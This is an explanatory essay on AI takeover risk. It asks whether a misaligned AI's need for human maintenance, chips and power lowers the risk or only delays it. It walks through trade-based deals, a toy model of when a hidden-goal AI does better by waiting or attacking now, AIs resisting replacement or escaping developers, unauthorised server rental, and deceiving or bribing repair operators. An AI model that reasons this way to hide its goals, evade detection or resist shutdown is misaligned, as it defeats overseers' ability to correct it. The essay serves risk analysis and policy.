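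Cotra also takes this route seriously. She can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find some solution but might need decades to develop a new kind of technology. He compares robots to aeroplanes, which outdo birds in some respects, though engineers are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Unlike robotics, the biological route has no production figures or test results yet, so it is mainly a reason to be less certain of any forecast of a late date.

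### What would change their minds

Both debaters named developments over the next two or three years that would move their forecasts. Some have already begun.

| Development | Effect on the forecast | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid numbers rise rapidly, even if the robots are mediocre | Earlier for Lee | Shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, from a small base |
| Humanoids become cheaper and easier to repair | Earlier for Lee | A child-sized model costs about $13,500; repair costs are unclear |
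| General-purpose robot control stops improving | Later for Cotra | Robots passed tests that Holson had thought far off |
| Robot hands improve steadily | Earlier for Cotra | Makers claim better touch sensing |
| Machines fail to take over more of the AI supply chain | Later for Cotra | Most factory humanoids are still on trial |

The rise in numbers is the clearest challenge to Lee, who said a rapid take-off would be a sign that he was wrong. He also said that people would probably remain essential if robotics advanced quickly but companies made very few humanoids. Denain and Rivière put the doubling time at six months for humanoids and about eight years for robotic arms, so the number of humanoids is growing much faster than the number of specialised machines, which he favours. Companies still made about 570,000 arms in 2025, roughly 35 for every humanoid.

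But Lee was looking for humanoids that employers could put into a growing share of jobs, and a robot that greets theme park visitors is weak evidence of that. Counterpoint expects clearer growth among logistics companies, electronics makers and car suppliers in the first half of 2027, according to ITHome. If those customers order again after a year of heavy use, Lee's doubts about durability will be much harder to defend. If they go back to fixed arms and human helpers, the 2026 shipments will look less like a sign that humanoids can fill a growing share of jobs.

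## Whether dependence on people reduces the risk or delays it

Even Cotra, who expects self-sufficient AI soon, thinks today's systems clearly lack the necessary abilities. A misaligned AI that appeared in the next few years would therefore need people to supply its power, parts and repairs. While it depended on them, people might discover its goals and correct them, or give it more to gain from peace than from conflict. But the AI might behave well only until it no longer needed them.

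### Refusing to do the work

The people who maintain an AI can stop, but how quickly this would affect the AI depends on what they withhold. If a utility cut off power to a data centre, the data centre would shut down once its backup generators ran out of fuel, usually within days. Stopping chip deliveries would take much longer to have an effect, since at IBM's failure rates a cluster takes 14 to 34 months to shrink by half. Withholding chips could keep an AI from growing, but it would do little to stop one that could cause a disaster within a week.

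The workers would also have to know that something was wrong. AI Impacts argues that a chip factory is easier to detect than a hidden goal, but a factory full of robots would show only that an AI might soon manage without people, not that it meant to attack them. Visible preparations are more useful as a warning of how much time people have left to check the AI's goals.

### Trading with a misaligned AI

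Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and AI systems could avoid conflict by trading with each other. They consider AIs of roughly human ability, which could attack humanity but might lose.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. A company would want to shut down or retrain an AI that shared only some of the company's goals, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. The AI would want to prevent this and would expect governments to side with the company. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict with invented payoffs, and they count shutting the AI down or retraining it as forms of human "attack".

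| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

A treaty would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AI broke it and won. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring.

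This calculation values distant trades as highly as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just require more trades. But suppose each trade has a probability q of being the last, perhaps because the company might replace the AI. The expected value of all the trades is then 3 ÷ q, which exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.0006. With one trade a day, that threshold is equivalent to about a 20% chance each year that trading ends. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are invented, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has much less reason to keep trading.

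War would also destroy some of what the two sides were fighting over. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% of the original total on average (0.5 × 80%), so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%.

An AI that depended on people would have more reason to accept peace. If it had only a one in four chance of keeping itself running after winning, war would be worth only 10% to it (0.5 × 80% × 0.25), and people could offer it a much smaller share. But this reason for peace would weaken as robots improved and the AI needed people less. If it later had an 80% chance of winning and no longer needed people, war would be worth 64% to it, so a peaceful split could leave people no more than 36%. People who expected this might prefer to fight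 now, while war was still worth 40% to them.

Salib and Goldstein call this the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. They argue that trade avoids the trap because it makes both sides richer. If trade doubled total resources before the balance of power changed, a 36% share would be worth 72% of today's total, and people would do better by keeping the peace. If trade added only a tenth, the same share would be worth just under 40%, which would not be enough to make peace the better choice.

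They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can reduce violence between people who will keep needing each other, but an AI might expect to stop needing people.

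Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal works only while human labour is worth something to AI. They think comparative advantage could keep it valuable long after AI is better than people at every task. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 from an hour of research or save $200 by spending that hour on server maintenance. It gains more by doing the research and paying a person $30 an hour for the maintenance, even if that person takes three hours. Their own example also has people maintaining the server farms while AIs do more valuable work.

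But comparative advantage would not guarantee people a living. Salib and Goldstein note that AIs might run short of something people also need, such as energy, and that keeping people alive could then cost more than their work was worth. A cheap robot could have the same effect. If it did the three hours of maintenance for $5, nobody would pay a person $90, even though the AI's time would still be better spent on other work. On their account, trade protects people most while AIs still need human workers.

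Contract rights could also help an AI end its dependence on people, because it could spend its earnings on robots and power plants. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs could use their wealth to become more dangerous, for example by buying weapons. They would make the rights conditional on AIs not increasing their ability to harm people, and would deny AIs a right to copy themselves freely or keep their abilities private. Enforcing these conditions would be difficult, because a robot that can repair a generator is useful both to an honest business and to an AI planning to survive without people.

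### When an AI would wait

Dependence on people may only delay the risk, because a patient AI, such as Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, would have no reason to reveal its goals while people were giving it what it needed.

Companies could meanwhile remove the dependence themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers will race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, since this would make production faster and cheaper. She also expects earlier AI systems to have already automated much of the industry, so the newest ones could take over the rest quickly. If she is right, the AI could end its dependence on people by doing the work companies give it, without having to build robots in secret or persuade anyone to betray humanity.

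It would, however, have to avoid being found out in the meantime. Suppose, as an illustration, that a takeover would succeed with probability 0.1 now, while the AI needs people, or 0.8 in five years, when it doesn't. Suppose also that each year there is a fixed chance c that people catch the AI or correct its goals. If it waits, its overall chance of success is

0.8 × (1 − c)⁵

With c at 20%, this is 0.8 × 0.8⁵ = 0.26, so the AI does better by waiting. With c at 40%, it is 0.8 × 0.6⁵ = 0.06, so the AI does better by acting now.

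| Yearly chance of catching or correcting the AI | Success if it waits | Better choice for the AI | Success with that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | Wait | 80% |
| 10% | 47% | Wait | 47% |
| 20% | 26% | Wait | 26% |
| 30% | 13% | Wait | 13% |
| 40% | 6% | Act now | 10% |

An AI that did not need people could attack today with an 80% chance of success. If nobody could catch a hidden goal, the need for people would delay the takeover by five years without making it less likely. If people caught or corrected one AI in five each year, the same delay would reduce the risk by about two-thirds. Dependence therefore reduces the risk to the extent that people can catch or correct AIs during the delay.

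A longer delay can make up for weak control, but only over many years. Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI is 50 years. If an AI waited that long with a 2% chance of being caught each year, it would have a 29% chance of success (0.8 × 0.98⁵⁰), about the same as if it waited five years with a 20% yearly chance of being caught.

In the model, strict control can also lead the AI to attack early. Once c exceeds about 34%, the AI does better by attacking immediately, and stricter checks no longer reduce its 10% chance of success. To reduce that chance, people would have to make an early attack harder, for example through better computer security. Even a failed early attack could kill many people.

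People might discourage such an attack by offering the AI a deal. If an AI facing a 40% yearly chance of discovery cared only about its average outcome, it should accept any deal worth more than a tenth of what it would gain by winning. Salib and Goldstein's proposal could be most useful in this situation, provided the AI believed people would keep their promise.

It is unrealistic to assume that every AI faces the same yearly chance of being caught. Suppose half of misaligned AIs face a 40% chance and the other half, which hide better, face 2%. The first half would attack now and succeed 10% of the time. The second half would wait and succeed 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.98⁵). The average success rate is 41%, whereas the formula gives 25% if every AI faces the average yearly chance of 21%. The 41% is higher because the AIs that benefit most from waiting are the ones people are least likely to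 catch.

Even if nobody discovered an AI's goals, it could also lose its chance if its developer replaced it with a newer model. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that an AI that wanted to design its own successor would have to solve the alignment problem in secret, or the successor might not share its goals. If that was too difficult, it might choose to escape from its developer. The difficulty of alignment could therefore push an AI to act before it could keep itself running without people.

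### Whether people could afford to cut off supply

Switching off one misbehaving AI in its developer's data centre would cost the company revenue and annoy its customers. It would do far more harm if hospitals, banks and power grids relied on the same AI and had no substitute. A threat to cut its power would then be hard to believe, because carrying it out would kill people. People might therefore lose much of their leverage over the AI years before robots could replace them.

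Stopping an AI that had already spread around the world would be harder still. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone: exploding nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power.

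Vermeer concluded that none of these options was likely to be reliable. The pulses could cripple the electric grids people need to survive, and other countries might mistake them for a nuclear attack. An internet shutdown would also cause great harm, and at best would contain the AI without destroying it. The specialised programs seemed more promising, but they are speculative and could themselves escape control. He recommends that governments plan with their partners before a crisis, and says that the lack of good responses makes prevention more important.

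His study does not show that withholding upkeep would fail against a dependent AI, because he assumed an AI that could already function without human maintainers. He also left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which he thinks are probably critical to a wider strategy. An AI that needed people would be easier to stop because it could not repair its own power supply. The study is better evidence that people should use their leverage before an AI becomes independent and spreads.

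People trying to stop an AI by cutting its power would also need to know whose power to cut. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack. A government that suspected a foreign rival might threaten the wrong target while the AI's suppliers kept supplying it.

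### Measuring the dependence and preserving it

One proposal is to track how many people AI systems need. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra says such measures will probably be more directly useful to policymakers than the date of full self-sufficiency. She would also ask whether these people need expert knowledge or could just follow an AI's instructions. A fall from millions of specialists to thousands of unskilled helpers would be a sign to governments that little time was left.

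The number would be hard to measure, since Cotra and Lee's guesses range from a thousand people to tens of millions. It could also give false comfort, because an AI might take over while it still needed millions of people, if they kept working for it. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says nobody should wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI before introducing alignment and control measures.

She also suggests watching for signs that particular AI systems are trying to become more self-sufficient, as Claude Opus 4.7 would if it tried to take over the world. An AI company could check whether its agents were renting servers without permission, and a regulator could ask why a data centre had ordered ten years' worth of spare parts.

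False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose that 10,000 companies are buying robots and spare parts and that a misaligned AI secretly controls one of them. A check that catches the AI 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the other companies would produce about 100 false alarms, so less than 1% of its alarms would be real. Investigators would need further evidence, such as the AI's records or signs that it had deceived its managers. The check would work better inside an AI company, where there is no ordinary business reason for an agent to rent its own servers without permission.

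Others would deliberately keep AI dependent on people. One reader of Understanding AI proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. The ban would also protect jobs, so it might win support from people who don't worry about AI takeover. Strong but clumsy robots would stay legal, and the reader thought countries could use them to fight any nation that broke the ban.

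Another reader suggested a milder rule that would let only an on-site operator control a repair robot, not someone over the internet. One person could supervise up to ten robots, which would keep the cost manageable. The first reader replied that a rule has to be enforceable worldwide, because companies and countries would profit from breaking it. Inspectors could check for dexterous hands more easily than for a hidden wireless connection.

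Even a ban on dexterous hands might not keep people necessary, because Physical Intelligence's robots managed several everyday tasks with simple pincer grippers. A ban that also covered such grippers would affect ordinary industrial robots and cost far more. The first reader admitted that even the original proposal would have a huge economic cost, but thought its benefits might be worth it.

The rule about on-site operators has a different weakness. Operators who relied on an AI to diagnose faults would probably do whatever it recommended, and the AI could also deceive or bribe them. The rule would protect people only if operators understood the repairs well enough to notice a suspicious instruction and could refuse it without losing their jobs.
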